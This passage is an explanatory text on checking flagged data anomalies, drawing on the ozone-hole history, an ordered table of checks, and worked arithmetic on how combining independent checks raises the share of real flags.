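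Poor communication probably caused more delay than the software did. In October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's colleagues, wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm ozone readings of around 200 units at the British station. The letter went to a NASA centre that did not run the satellite instruments, and the satellite data for that month was still unprocessed. The British readings were not in the international archive that NASA used to check its satellites. If they had been, the team could have compared them with readings from the South Pole station. Japanese scientists had also measured unusually low ozone in Antarctica, but their report at a 1984 conference received little attention.

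### An order of checks

These cases suggest investigating a flag in order, starting with checks that take little effort and affect all the later ones, because a better model can't correct a wrong record.

| Check | What it can exclude | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The original record | Typing mistakes, wrong units, needless adjustments | The instrument gave a false reading |
| Missing values | Filled-in values that look like measurements | The gaps depend on something unrecorded |
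| Suspected hidden factors | The factors tested | Factors nobody thought of |
| Another model | A quirk of one method | A fault in the data that both models share |
| New data | A chance pattern | A bias that affects the new data too |
| An independent measurement | A fault in the original instrument | A fault in the second instrument |

The record includes every change made between the original measurement and the model's input. Comparing Germany's adjusted death figures with the original ones would have shown that the 2019 dip came largely from the adjustment.

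Missing values need a separate check because they may have been filled in with numbers nobody measured, which makes the record look complete. In the Boston intensive-care data, one rule's lower cutoff was just above the average oxygen ratio, a clue that someone had replaced missing values with that average.

To test a suspected hidden factor, researchers can group cases by that factor and check the predictions within each group. If the heating model's predictions are accurate for occupied homes and too high for empty ones, occupancy probably explains the flag. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) recommends similar questions for unusual collisions. An anomaly that appears consistently in different parts of the detector is more likely to be real than one that varies with the state of one instrument. Neither comparison helps with a factor that nobody recorded.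 If the question is whether a treatment works, random assignment can deal with such factors, as it did in the dialysis trial.

A second model is most useful if it makes different assumptions. In the invented German example, a straight line fitted to the scaled-up deaths gives an excess of about 77,000, compared with 154,000 from the curve that followed the dip. This gap would have exposed the problem even if nobody had known about the scaling. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, since different models can learn the same misleading pattern, as happened with the apparent benefit of asthma.

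New data is especially important when someone found the pattern by searching. If a computer searches 100 unrelated places for something that has a 1% chance of appearing in each, it has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of finding at least one. Grosso and colleagues therefore say that an exploratory search produces suggestions, and that physicists should test them on data not used in the search or correct for the number of places searched. Most of the relationships proposed from the stroke models failed when tested on later patients. But new data from the same source can repeat an old bias, as when a detector that reads 15% too high produces the same false excess the next year.

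The strongest check is a measurement from a second instrument that can't fail for the same reason as the first. For the simple machine, an engineer could find δ without knowing θ by measuring the heat that friction produces. This check can also show that the expert is wrong, which a new model trained on the same records usually can't. The South Pole readings show that the second instrument needs checking too.

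The order of checks should change when delay is dangerous. If a flag might mean a gas leak, the company should send someone with a gas detector before it looks at the records. Weather centres can't wait for new data, because they need the forecast within hours, but they can compare neighbouring stations immediately.

Combining several checks can greatly raise the share of flags that are real. Suppose a check correctly dismisses 90% of the gas company's 495 false flags and wrongly dismisses 10% of its 90 real ones. About 50 false flags and 81 real ones remain, so 62% are real. A second check that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes would leave about 5 false flags and 73 real ones, or 94% real. If the second check made the same mistakes as the first, it would dismiss nothing more and the share would stay at 62%. Two models trained on the same faulty records can make nearly the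 same mistakes, so using the second to check the first may add little.

Each check also loses some real anomalies. If each of the six checks wrongly dismissed 10% of the real anomalies that reached it, only 48 of the 90 would be left. Giving a dismissed flag a lower priority is therefore safer than deleting the data behind it. NASA's team could map the ozone hole from its 1983 readings because the software had flagged them without deleting them.
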